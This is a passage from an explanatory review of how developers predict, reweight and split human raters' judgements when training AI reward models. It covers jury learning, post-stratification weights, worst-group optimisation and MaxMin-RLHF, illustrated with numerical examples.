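| Prompted | Text, profile and reasoning | 0.426 | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Trained | Text only | 0.357 | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained | Text and profile | 0.355 | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Trained | Text, profile and reasoning | 0.351 | 0.181 | 0.075 |

For individuals, the profile made almost no difference, and every version performed poorly. Accuracy, averaged over the two labels, was between 56% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. For groups, the profile reduced the squared error by about 10%. For the whole pool, it reduced the error by between a fifth and a third, or by more than a third for trained models that also reasoned about the rater.

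Wang and colleagues also measured how much demographics could explain raters' disagreement about each item. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

An attribute that explains 6.2% of the variance can be nearly useless for predicting one rater's judgement and still decide the outcome when a developer reweights the groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 62.5% of one and 37.5% of the other find a text offensive. Group membership then explains 6.25% of the variance, and knowing a person's group raises the accuracy of the best guess about their judgement from 50% to only 62.5%. But if a developer asked 100 people from each group, the two majorities would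 almost always disagree, so the overall result could depend on how much weight each group received.

Combining many attributes doesn't necessarily explain much more. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge harm from AI, 24 predictors built from raters' demographic and psychological traits and their interactions together explained 6.9% of the variance in ratings. The figures from Wang and colleagues cover only disagreement about the same item, so they aren't directly comparable with this one.

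The σ²/n argument explains the gains for groups better than those for the whole pool, because the group shifts cancel out across the pool. In the car-free example, 70% of raters have a shift of +0.18 and 30% have a shift of −0.42, which average to zero. A model that already had the right baseline would gain nothing there from learning the shifts, so at least part of the whole-pool improvement must come from a better estimate of the baseline.

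Wang and colleagues asked models directly what share of people would find each text offensive, and the estimates came closer to the data when the models had a rater's profile and used reasoning. With the text alone, the models put the share below 10% for 37% of the items, compared with 17% in the data. Adding a profile and reasoning reduced the 37% to 26%. Describing a particular rater apparently made the models less likely to predict near-unanimous agreement.

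Some of the gain may come from variation in the model's answers rather than from accurate information about the raters. A model that sees only the text tends to give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its average is close to 0 or 1. Different profiles produce different answers and move the average away from these extremes, which could reduce the squared error even if the profiles were wrong. A comparison with shuffled profiles, like the one Cai and Zafarani made, would separate the two explanations.

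Models predicted the share of offended people more accurately by estimating it directly from the text than by simulating each rater and averaging the results. The direct estimates had a squared error of 0.065 when the models were prompted and 0.045 when they were trained, compared with 0.075 for the best average of simulated raters. Profiles and reasoning reduced the errors of the direct estimates to 0.050 and 0.037, respectively.

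The models were much worse at predicting the group shifts. Given a profile but no instruction to reason about it, they nearly always predicted no shift. With reasoning, the prompted models sometimes correctly predicted that a group would react unusually to a particular text, but they predicted the direction of the shift correctly less than 4 percentage points more often than chance. The reasoning could also rely on stereotypes. In one example, it treated women as more sensitive to certain kinds of offence, although the prompt prohibited inferring an opinion from an identity.

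### Stated attitudes

Demographics may predict ratings weakly because they are only a rough guide to what people believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured beliefs directly. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their attitudes and identity. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swearing, and five were harmless and written in African American English, a group of dialects that people and software often mistake for offensive language. The table shows the correlation between each attitude and a rater's average score for the posts. A dash means the association was not significant.

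| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | Posts with swearing, rated as offensive | African American English posts, rated as racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | – | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.17 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | 0.25 | – |

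Attitudes predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts far better than demographics did. Based on squared correlations, raters' racist beliefs explained 33% of the variance in ratings and their political leaning explained 19%. The difference between men and women corresponds to about 3%. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

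Conservative raters were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing. A model therefore has to learn how a rater's attitudes interact with the content, because a single correction for strictness can't adjust the same rater's judgements in opposite directions for different texts.

These correlations probably overstate how well attitudes predict a single rating. Each uses a rater's average over five posts, which removes some of the noise in individual ratings. Raters also answered the attitude questions last, which may have led some to give answers consistent with their ratings. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 more varied posts and answered only one question per attitude. Racist beliefs were again associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, and conservative politics with higher ratings of posts in African American English, but several of the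 other associations were no longer significant.

An attitude question can also predict a rating well because it is nearly the same as the rating question. *Who and What?* (2026) found only two rater characteristics that were associated with toxicity ratings in each of three portions of a dataset. Both concerned the individual post: whether the rater was fine with seeing it, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Someone who wants a post removed will usually call it toxic, so the answer adds little to the rating. The attitudes most useful to a developer are specific enough to be relevant to the topic but general enough to ask about once and apply to many items.

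Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, recruited 43 British raters and collected up to 23 labels for each of 1,600 posts. They measured the raters' attitudes with three established questionnaires. The first measures right-wing authoritarianism, which involves traditional and culturally conservative beliefs. The second measures social dominance orientation, the view that inequality between groups is natural or desirable. The third measures hostile neosexism, which includes denying that women still face discrimination and opposing measures to improve their position.

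Raters with high authoritarianism were more likely than those with moderate scores to label posts as sexist, while raters with high social dominance or neosexism were less likely to do so. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarianism goes with a protective attitude towards women, which could make people quicker to object to an insult. All three attitudes sound right-wing, so a single question about politics might hide their opposing effects. Gender had no significant effect once the researchers corrected for testing several characteristics.

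The size of these effects is very uncertain because there were only 43 raters. If the reported coefficients are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for yes-or-no labels, high authoritarianism multiplied the odds of a sexist label by about 14, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 89. Raters with very high authoritarianism didn't differ significantly from those with moderate scores, which is odd if the trait has such a strong effect. The raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance.

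### When more information about a rater hurts

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether language models could use these attitudes to predict each rater's labels. They tried a short description, with the rater's demographics and a summary of each questionnaire score, and a full description, with every question and answer. The short description worked better with FLAN-T5, the model they tested most thoroughly.

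| FLAN-T5 prompt | Macro-F1 without training | Macro-F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and text only | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| With a short description of the rater | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| With the full questionnaire | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| With the full questionnaire and example ratings | 59.0 | 62.2 |

The first column uses the labels from the original datasets, "sexist" for some posts and "misogynistic" for others, while the second uses the broader label "gender-based violence". In both columns, the full questionnaire did worse than the summary, and without training it did worse than no description at all. The full questionnaire may have been too long for FLAN-T5, which learned from texts of at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Without training, adding example ratings to the full questionnaire did not change any score, so the model may never have processed the examples.

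Among the other models, the better format varied. After training, Llama 2 and Llama 3 did better with the full questionnaire than with the summary. Mistral's score fell from 59.2 to 52.6 with the summary and to 41.0 with the full questionnaire, but rose to 67.4 with the summary and example ratings together. Developers would have to test the format on the model they plan to use.

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used what Reddit users had written about themselves to predict their verdicts on other people's behaviour. Statements about demographics predicted verdicts better than any other type of self-description, but five of the user's past comments on similar matters worked better still. Using many or all of a user's posts gave worse results than using those five comments.

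### Comparing past ratings, value profiles and demographics

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared several kinds of rater information on the same scale. They trained one version of a language model to predict ratings from the item alone, and another to predict them from the item and some information about the rater. They then tested both on raters who hadn't appeared in training. They scored the predictions with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to train reward models. The usable information is the drop in the average penalty when the model has the extra information:

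usable information = average penalty without rater information − average penalty with it

In the car-free example, a model without any rater information would give A a probability of 62% and have an average penalty of 0.664. A model given each rater's stance would give A a probability of 80% for opponents and 20% for supporters, which lowers the average penalty to 0.500. Stance therefore provides 0.164 units of usable information. The amount of usable information depends on the model, since a weak one may fail to use a helpful fact in a questionnaire, as FLAN-T5 perhaps did.

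Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets to compare how well a rater's demographics, past ratings and value profile predict their judgements. A value profile is a short text describing the rater's values, with typical phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Sensitivity to potential harm". One language model wrote the profile from the rater's past ratings, and another used only the profile and the new item to predict the rater's judgement.

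| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings | Did demographics help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Questions in a US opinion survey | 10,000 | 731,000 | Yes, more than value profiles |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Toxic comments | 864 | 37,000 | Little |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 | Little |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | 4,500 | 199,000 | No demographics recorded |
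| Habermas-Likert | Political opinions in the UK | 259 | 3,100 | Little, but results are noisy |
| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 1,400 | 8,000 | Little, but results are noisy |

Past ratings generally contained the most usable information, followed by value profiles and then demographics. In the four large datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings they were based on. Combining a profile with demographics usually worked better than using either alone. The quality of a profile depended on the model that wrote it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's profiles helped on all four large datasets, while those by two smaller models didn't help significantly on DICES.

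This evidence has limits for preference aggregation. PRISM, its only dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, is one of two datasets with too few ratings to give precise results. In ValuePrism, the "raters" are moral values, rights and duties that the researchers treated as people. The profiles also came from past ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people might write or correct their own profiles, but these could predict ratings less well, because people's statements of their values may leave out what drives their judgements.

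OpinionQA was the exception because its demographics include political affiliation, which is closer to a stated attitude and strongly predicts answers to a political survey. It is therefore consistent with the evidence on attitudes, and provides little evidence that age, gender or education predict a rater's judgement.

Sorensen and colleagues also used value profiles to sort raters into groups. They began with 100 candidate profiles and calculated how well each one predicted each rater's past answers. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the best predictions when they matched each rater with the most suitable one. Raters with the same profile formed a cluster. Because the method compares raters with profiles and not with one another, it works even if no two raters have judged the same item.

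Two clusters of raters preserved 60% of the usable information in DICES and 51% in OpinionQA, and eight worked about as well as giving every rater an individual profile. The toxicity and moral judgement datasets were harder to summarise, perhaps because people disagreed about more things. Clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping. Two clusters did better than grouping by country in DICES, and four did better than grouping by religiosity in the toxicity data and by political ideology in OpinionQA.

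In OpinionQA, the clusters largely matched political ideology, with one made up almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. In DICES, they cut across every demographic group and reflected how sensitive people were to toxic language in general. Grouping DICES raters by gender or ethnicity would therefore put people who disagree together and separate people who agree. However, a developer can't assign a new rater to a cluster until the rater has judged some items, whereas demographics and stated attitudes are available from the start.

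### Whom the models predict worst

Even with past ratings, models don't predict everyone equally well. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods, none of which used demographics, on 46 English datasets. They measured each rater's disagreement as the share of other raters who gave a different answer on a text, averaged over all texts.

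The methods made larger errors on raters with higher disagreement scores. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the score raised the mean squared error by 2.5% of the square of the rating scale's length, or 250 on a scale from 0 to 100. The result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues varied the mix of datasets and when they left out each family of methods in turn.

The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference, which suggests that collecting more ratings from people with unusual views won't necessarily make models predict their judgements as well as everyone else's. Past ratings may still be informative, because every rater had at least one in the training data and the study didn't test the effect of removing any.

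A rater may disagree with others because of carelessness or a consistent minority view, and the disagreement score doesn't distinguish the two. Asking the rater the same questions again would help to tell them apart. The model's errors in predicting a careless rater's answers are unavoidable and do little harm, but if the rater holds a consistent minority view, the model misrepresents the kind of rater whose judgement perspectivists most want to preserve. Such misrepresentation is a particular concern for methods such as jury learning, which count predicted ratings as votes.

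## Reweighting: jury learning and group weights

The simplest way to reweight raters is to multiply each rating by a number, for instance so that the weighted group shares match a census. Jury learning reweights raters less directly, by giving them seats on a jury and using a model to predict the jurors' votes.

### How jury learning reaches a verdict

Gordon and colleagues built their system to detect toxic comments, using a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. Five raters scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each rater scored at least 20 comments and reported their gender, race, education, age, political affiliation and a few other characteristics. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

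Five ratings can't fill a jury of 12, and a new comment has no ratings, so a model has to predict the jurors' ratings. Gordon and colleagues adapted a network designed for recommendation tasks, such as predicting whether a streaming subscriber will like a film. Its inputs are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that training adjusts until similar things have similar numbers. One embedding represents the comment's text and comes from a language model trained on tweets. Another represents the individual rater, and others represent the rater's groups. The network combines them, so it can learn that a group is strict about one kind of comment and lenient about another. The group embeddings help with raters who have given few ratings, while the rater's own embedding lets a prediction differ from the group's pattern.

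Reaching a verdict takes four steps:

1. The developer allots the seats, 12 by default, using any characteristic in the data. A seat can go to a woman, to a Black LGBTQ+ woman or to a particular rater.
2. The program randomly draws raters who fit the seats.
3. The model predicts each juror's rating. The jury decides yes-or-no questions by majority vote and gives scores by averaging.
4. The program repeats the draw, 100 times in the main evaluation, and adopts the verdict of the median jury.

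Drawing many juries matters because a single jury's verdict depends on which jurors happen to be picked. Suppose a developer allots eight seats to opponents of car-free streets and four to supporters, and 80% of opponents and 20% of supporters choose answer A (keep cars), as in the earlier example. If the raters come from a large pool, about 70% of such juries favour A, 19% tie and 11% favour answer B (go car-free). The median jury favours A, and the spread shows how secure that verdict is. Taking the median of many juries' averages also reduces the effect of the model's errors about a few jurors, though Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it helps much less if the model is wrong about most of them.

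A group can have seats on a jury and still have no influence on a yes-or-no verdict. The four supporters lose in the median jury, as they would in an ordinary majority vote. They have more effect when the jury gives an average score, because every juror's score then affects the result.

A developer can also search for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. If group k has p<sub>k</sub> seats now and p\*<sub>k</sub> seats in the new jury, the program minimises

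Σ (p<sub>k</sub> − p\*<sub>k</sub>)²

while keeping the total at 12 and requiring the opposite result. In the car-free case, moving two seats to the supporters would produce an expected tie, so three seats must move before B wins. Because the formula squares each change, it prefers several small changes to one large one. Moving two seats from one group to another costs 8, but moving one seat between each of two pairs of groups costs only 4.

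The jury can change with the topic. In one example, six seats stay the same for every tweet, and the other six go to women if the tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". A developer could also sort comments by topic automatically and give each topic its own jury, and would then have to choose the topics as well as the jurors.

### How accurately the model predicts jurors

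Gordon and colleagues compared their model with a standard classifier, which uses the same language model but makes one prediction per comment for everyone. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on the scale from 0 to 4.

| What the models predicted | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings, all test raters | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Individual ratings, Asian raters | 0.83 | 0.62 |
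| Individual ratings, Black raters | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Individual ratings, jurors that moderators chose | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Average rating by ten people | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. A version with the group embeddings but no rater embedding had an error of 0.81 across all test raters, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the gain. This fits the finding that past ratings usually predict a person's judgement better than demographics do. The test used new comments but raters who were already in the training data, which is fair because jury learning draws all its jurors from the dataset. For the same reason, a developer can't include a group on a jury if the dataset has no raters from it.

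The last row comes from 550 comments that ten people had rated. Jury learning had an advantage because it used the identities of those ten, while the standard classifier had to predict their average without that information. The result therefore doesn't show that jury learning is better at estimating what people in general think. If the model's errors about different jurors were independent, averaging ten of them should reduce the error from 0.61 to about 0.19 (0.61/√10). The actual error was 0.27, which suggests that some errors affect many jurors at once, and repeated draws can't remove those.

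### What moderators did with it

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of communities on Discord, Reddit and Twitch to find out what juries people would choose. Each moderator saw sample comments from a hypothetical platform and allocated 12 jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The jury analysis covers 16 moderators because two misunderstood the "Other" option.

The raters behind an average comment in the dataset were 74% white. Compared with those raters, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

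On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The comments whose classification changed were more divisive. Pairs of raters disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The 13.6% figure combines the effect of the moderators' choices with the effect of using a different model. A jury with the same composition as the dataset would probably have changed some decisions too, and comparing the moderators' juries with that one would have isolated the effect of their composition. The study also can't show whether the changes were improvements, because there was no agreed standard for the right answer.

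### Who may choose the jury

Gordon and colleagues give the responsibility for choosing a jury to whoever builds the classifier. They argue that ordinary training also relies on a jury, the people who happened to label the data, and that it is better to choose a jury openly than to inherit one without noticing. They also encourage wider participation in the choice. In their main scenario, the founder of a news-sharing site brings in community members, who try out different juries and agree on one.

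Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could deliberately exclude a group that a decision affects, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They say jury learning offers a fairer procedure but doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. A company might also use its jury to avoid blame for moderation decisions, although they insist that the company remains responsible for them. A diverse jury may also require data on sensitive matters such as sexual orientation, which an attacker could recover.

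"Jury Learning" proposes transparency as its main safeguard, with organisations publishing the composition of their juries and letting anyone test alternatives. Outsiders could then object, much as American lawyers can bring a Batson challenge when the other side removes jurors on impermissible grounds. But a judge rules on a Batson challenge, whereas nobody has to act on an objection to a company's jury. Batson also forbids lawyers to remove jurors because of their race, while jury learning lets developers allot seats by race.

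The grounds for choosing jurors matter as much as who chooses them. When moderators explained why they had given a group more or less voice, seven mentioned its experience or knowledge of the issues, and six mentioned marginalisation or historical harm. Three considered whether they expected the group to recognise what other groups found toxic. Experience and past harm are reasons to listen to people whatever they conclude, but choosing people for their expected verdict comes close to deciding the case in advance. Searching for counterfactual juries makes this easy because it shows which seats to change to get a different result. Developers could reduce the temptation by fixing and publishing the jury's composition before they see any verdicts.

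### Later versions of the jury

Xu and Jurgens place jury learning in a family of models that represent each rater by an embedding. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes one successor, which uses raters' demographics to divide the work among specialised subnetworks. This model matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested and trained about twice as fast. It improved most clearly on safety ratings, where raters disagreed a lot, and performed similarly to jury learning on politeness and toxicity.

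*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a jury to choose a chatbot's answers rather than to label comments. Each juror is a small reward model that applies one person's weights to scoring functions shared by all jurors. Adding a juror only requires estimating that person's weights, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several answers, the jurors rank them and a voting rule picks one. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular option and transfers its votes. Language models often write several nearly identical answers, and under simpler rules these could split the votes of like-minded jurors.

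In a test with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the jury's composition and the voting rule both substantially affected which answers won. Freedman drew jurors at random, with equal numbers from each period, and left better ways of choosing a representative jury to future work. The method makes it easier to update a jury as values change, but someone still has to choose its members.

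### Matching known population shares

A developer who wants ratings to reflect a known population can borrow a standard technique from survey research, post-stratification. If a group makes up a share P of the population and a share S of the raters, each of its members gets the weight

w = P / S

The weights enter the training of a reward model by multiplying the penalty for each comparison:

total penalty = Σ w<sub>i</sub> × [−ln(probability the model gave to choice i)]

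With 70 opponents and 30 supporters, giving the two sides equal influence requires a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, for each opponent and 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, for each supporter. The 56 opponents and 6 supporters who choose A have a total weight of 50 out of 100, which produces the tie described earlier. Adjustments for real surveys can be just as large. *KorNAT* (2024), a test of how well language models match Korean social values, used a survey in which people aged 60 and over were 11.47% of respondents but 19.96% of the population. Correcting for age alone would give each of them a weight of 1.74.

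*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in a simulation. The researchers started with 3,000 tweets that people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. They simulated a population with a strict half, who were more likely than average to find a tweet offensive, and a lenient half, who were less likely. One training set had six labels per tweet from the lenient half and three from the strict half. The formula gives these labels weights of 0.75 and 1.5, a ratio of one to two, so the researchers included each strict label twice.

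For offensive language, the duplication removed most of the bias in the model's probabilities. They came about as close to the true share of offended people as the probabilities of a model trained on a balanced pool. The accuracy of the model's yes-or-no predictions barely changed, because an error of a few points rarely moves a share across 50%. Reward models are more sensitive to such errors, because the reward gap depends on the share itself and the last step of RLHF magnifies the gap.

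The adjustment didn't help with hate speech overall, though it appeared to help with tweets that divided raters. Eckman and colleagues attribute the lack of overall improvement to the rarity of hate speech, but the design may also have contributed. Lenient raters' chance of labelling a harmless tweet as hate speech couldn't fall below zero, while strict raters' chance could rise freely. Raters in the balanced pool therefore labelled more tweets as hate speech than the original raters, whose judgements served as the standard.

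Weighting can correct only for the characteristics it uses. As *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) explains, post-stratification implicitly assumes that the people in each group are a random sample of that group in the population. The car-free example breaks this assumption, because 20 of the 70 opponents own car parks. In the city described earlier, 55% of residents are opponents but only 1% own car parks. Weighting by stance alone gives A 53% of the vote, because owners still make up two-sevenths of the opponents. Weighting by ownership as well lowers this to the 49% calculated earlier, so B wins. Eckman and colleagues add that weighting requires accurate population figures and honest answers from raters.

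Using more characteristics soon leaves too few raters in each group. Three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 36 combinations, so a pool of 100 would have fewer than three raters for each on average. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting samples, notes the same problem. One solution is raking, which adjusts the weights until the totals for each characteristic match the target population, without trying to match every combination.

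Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a statistical model instead. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chatbots. Their version of the Bradley-Terry formula gives each chatbot a general score and separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. To estimate a score for the whole population, they averaged the adjustments using population shares:

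population score = general score + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average political adjustment)

The factor 1/√3 keeps three sets of adjustments on roughly the same scale as one. Age affected the rankings most. On average, a chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The method can estimate scores for combinations of groups with few raters, but only by assuming that the effect of age is the same for every ethnic group and political affiliation. Petrova and colleagues ranked whole chatbots, though the same calculation could score individual answers.

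### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a result depend more heavily on fewer people. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If ratings are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of their weighted average is σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². Setting this equal to σ²/n, the variance of an unweighted average of n ratings, and solving for n gives the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide to statistical software, traces the most common version of the calculation to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965.

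When the two sides in the car-free example count equally, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 119, so the effective sample size is 10,000/119, or about 84. The developer could have got the same precision from 42 opponents and 42 supporters. The table shows how much several rules reduce the effective sample size.

| Rule | Share for A | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pool everyone | 62% | 100 |
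| Match the city's population by stance only | 53% | 90 |
| Weight both sides equally | 50% | 84 |
| Match the city's population by stance and car park ownership | 49% | 79 |
| Drop the owners, then weight both sides equally | 46% | 75 |

These losses are modest because every group that gains weight has at least 30 members. If a pool of 100 had only two supporters and the developer gave them half the total weight, the effective sample size would be about 8, and a careless rating from one supporter could decide the result. Recruiting more supporters would work much better than weighting the two more heavily.

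*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of AI users, lost much of its precision when its researchers weighted the sample to match the general population. The weighted sample was only as precise as a sample of about 620 people, less than a third of the number who had answered. The researchers considered the general population the wrong target for a study of AI users and didn't use these weights for their main results.

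Kish's formula is exact only under certain conditions. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* notes that unequal weights can be efficient when some groups vary much more than others. The figure of 84 is accurate because both sides split 80 to 20 and so vary equally. The rules that treat owners separately are harder to assess because all the owners chose A.

### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

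Population weights stay fixed during training. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, let the weights change in response to the model's errors. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO minimises the average penalty over all comparisons. Their method minimises the average penalty of whichever group has the highest:

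minimise over models: max<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>

Here L<sub>g</sub> is the average penalty for group g. After each comparison from group g, the algorithm updates the group's weight α<sub>g</sub>:

α<sub>g</sub> ← α<sub>g</sub> × exp(η × (N/N<sub>g</sub>) × penalty)

It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and updates the language model using the new weight. The constant η sets how fast the weights change. N is the total number of comparisons and N<sub>g</sub> the number from group g, so the ratio N/N<sub>g</sub> compensates for small groups coming up less often. Groups whose preferences the model keeps predicting badly gain weight, so training concentrates on them.

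The same objective can be applied to a reward model that gives each answer a single score. In the car-free example, at the pooled reward gap of 0.49, the average penalty is 0.58 for opponents and 0.87 for supporters. The supporters' weight rises and the gap shrinks to zero, where both penalties are 0.69. Moving the gap in either direction from there would increase one group's penalty.

Group size doesn't affect this result. If only 1% of residents supported car-free streets, population weights would give A 79% of the vote, but worst-group training would still produce a tie. Proportional weighting suits a developer who wants to know what a population prefers, while worst-group weighting is for guaranteeing every group a minimum. On a single question with a shared score, that guarantee in effect gives a veto to any group whose majority disagrees with another's.

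That makes the choice of groups very important. If a developer treated the 20 car park owners as a separate group, the owners could force a tie even if the other 80 raters strongly preferred B. A group of careless raters could do the same. If its members choose at random, their average penalty is lowest when the gap is zero, so the algorithm would keep the gap at zero even if everyone else preferred A. The method helps the group whose choices are hardest to predict, which isn't always the group that the model serves worst.

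The veto is weaker in the method as Ramesh and colleagues designed it. They add the rater's group to the prompt, so the model can learn different answers for different groups. The weights then mainly determine how much training effort each group receives. A developer who wants one answer for everyone loses this flexibility. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that concentrating on the worst group may be too cautious and reduce average performance. They offer a setting that balances worst-group performance against average performance, but leave open how to choose its value.

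In simulations with two groups, their method had lower worst-group error than ordinary training or weighting by group size. Its advantage over size weighting was small when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, size weighting had no effect and their method still helped.

They also tested a small language model, Gemma-2B, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. However, the training data treated each country's most popular answer as its preference and compared it with another option chosen at random. People who preferred a less popular answer therefore had no influence, however much weight their country received.

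### Limits on the weights, and proportional alternatives

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) limits how far each group's weight can move from its share of the training data. With groups of 70% and 30% and a limit of 10 percentage points, the supporters' weight could rise to 40% at most. A would then get 56% of the weighted vote, compared with 62% under pooling and 50% under unrestricted worst-group training. The limit prevents a tiny group from taking control, but the developer has to decide how large to make the limit.

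Their experiments provide little support for changing group weights alone. When they altered the mix of groups between training and testing, adjusting only the weights raised accuracy for the worst group from 76.15% to 76.76% with one language model and lowered it from 83.44% to 83.39% with another. Their full method reached 81.65% with the first model, but it also protects against changes in the prompts and unreliable preferences. The groups were clusters of similar texts, and reward functions generated the preferences, so the results provide little evidence about groups of people.

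Small groups are also difficult because weighting can't add information that their few ratings lack. MaxMin-RLHF, a related method, trains a separate reward model for each group and then optimises for the group with the lowest reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found the same weakness in this method, which performed poorly when that group was a minority. The paper's alternative learns what the groups have in common from everyone's ratings, and improved the win rate by up to 20%.

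*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) returns to proportionality without using rater metadata. Its method infers from the comparisons which population shares are possible, then trains the language model to reflect those shares in its answers. If 62% of people prefer A and 38% prefer B, a fully proportional chatbot would recommend A 62% of the time, whereas ordinary RLHF can lead it to recommend A more than 99% of the time. Two users who ask the same question could then get opposite advice, which may be acceptable on a matter of opinion but not on one of fact.

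## Splitting: a separate reward model for each group

Splitting gives opponents and supporters of car-free streets separate reward models, so each answer gets two scores and the developer has to decide how to use them. Under reweighting, both groups still share one score for each answer.

### Turning several scores into answers

In the car-free example, the reward model for the 70 opponents scores answer A (keep cars) above answer B (go car-free) by 1.39, and the model for the 30 supporters scores B above A by the same amount. The table shows four ways to use the two models, assuming the chatbot starts with even odds and β is 0.1, as before.

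| Use of the two reward models | What the chatbot recommends | Raters who get the answer they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Give each side its own chatbot | A to opponents, B to supporters | 80 of 100 |
| Average the scores, weighted by number of raters | A, over 99% of the time | 62 of 100 |
| Average the scores equally | A and B equally often | 50 of 100 |
| Maximise the score of the worse-off side | A and B equally often | 50 of 100 |

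The weighted average gives a gap of 0.55, slightly more than the 0.49 from pooling, because averaging scores is different from averaging votes. The equal average gives a gap of zero because the two groups' scores cancel out. Separate chatbots satisfy the most raters, but not the 14 opponents who chose B or the 6 supporters who chose A, and the developer has to know which side each user is on. The other three uses produce one chatbot for everyone, so the developer still has to decide how much each group counts.

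### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of the worst-off rule. At each step, its algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot's current answers the lowest average score, then adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. Worst-group weighting inside a single model differs slightly because it favours the group whose choices are hardest to predict.

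They justify separate reward models with a theorem about what a group loses by sharing one. The loss is the difference, by the group's own scores, between a chatbot trained for that group alone and the shared chatbot. It is at least

constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the highest minimum loss. But the max-min rule also trains a single chatbot, so when two groups want opposite answers it can only divide the loss between them.

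Their first experiment avoided this conflict. In it, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but long, while the max-min rule produced reviews that were both positive and short. Neither answer A nor answer B satisfies both groups in this way, though a third answer might.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

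| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

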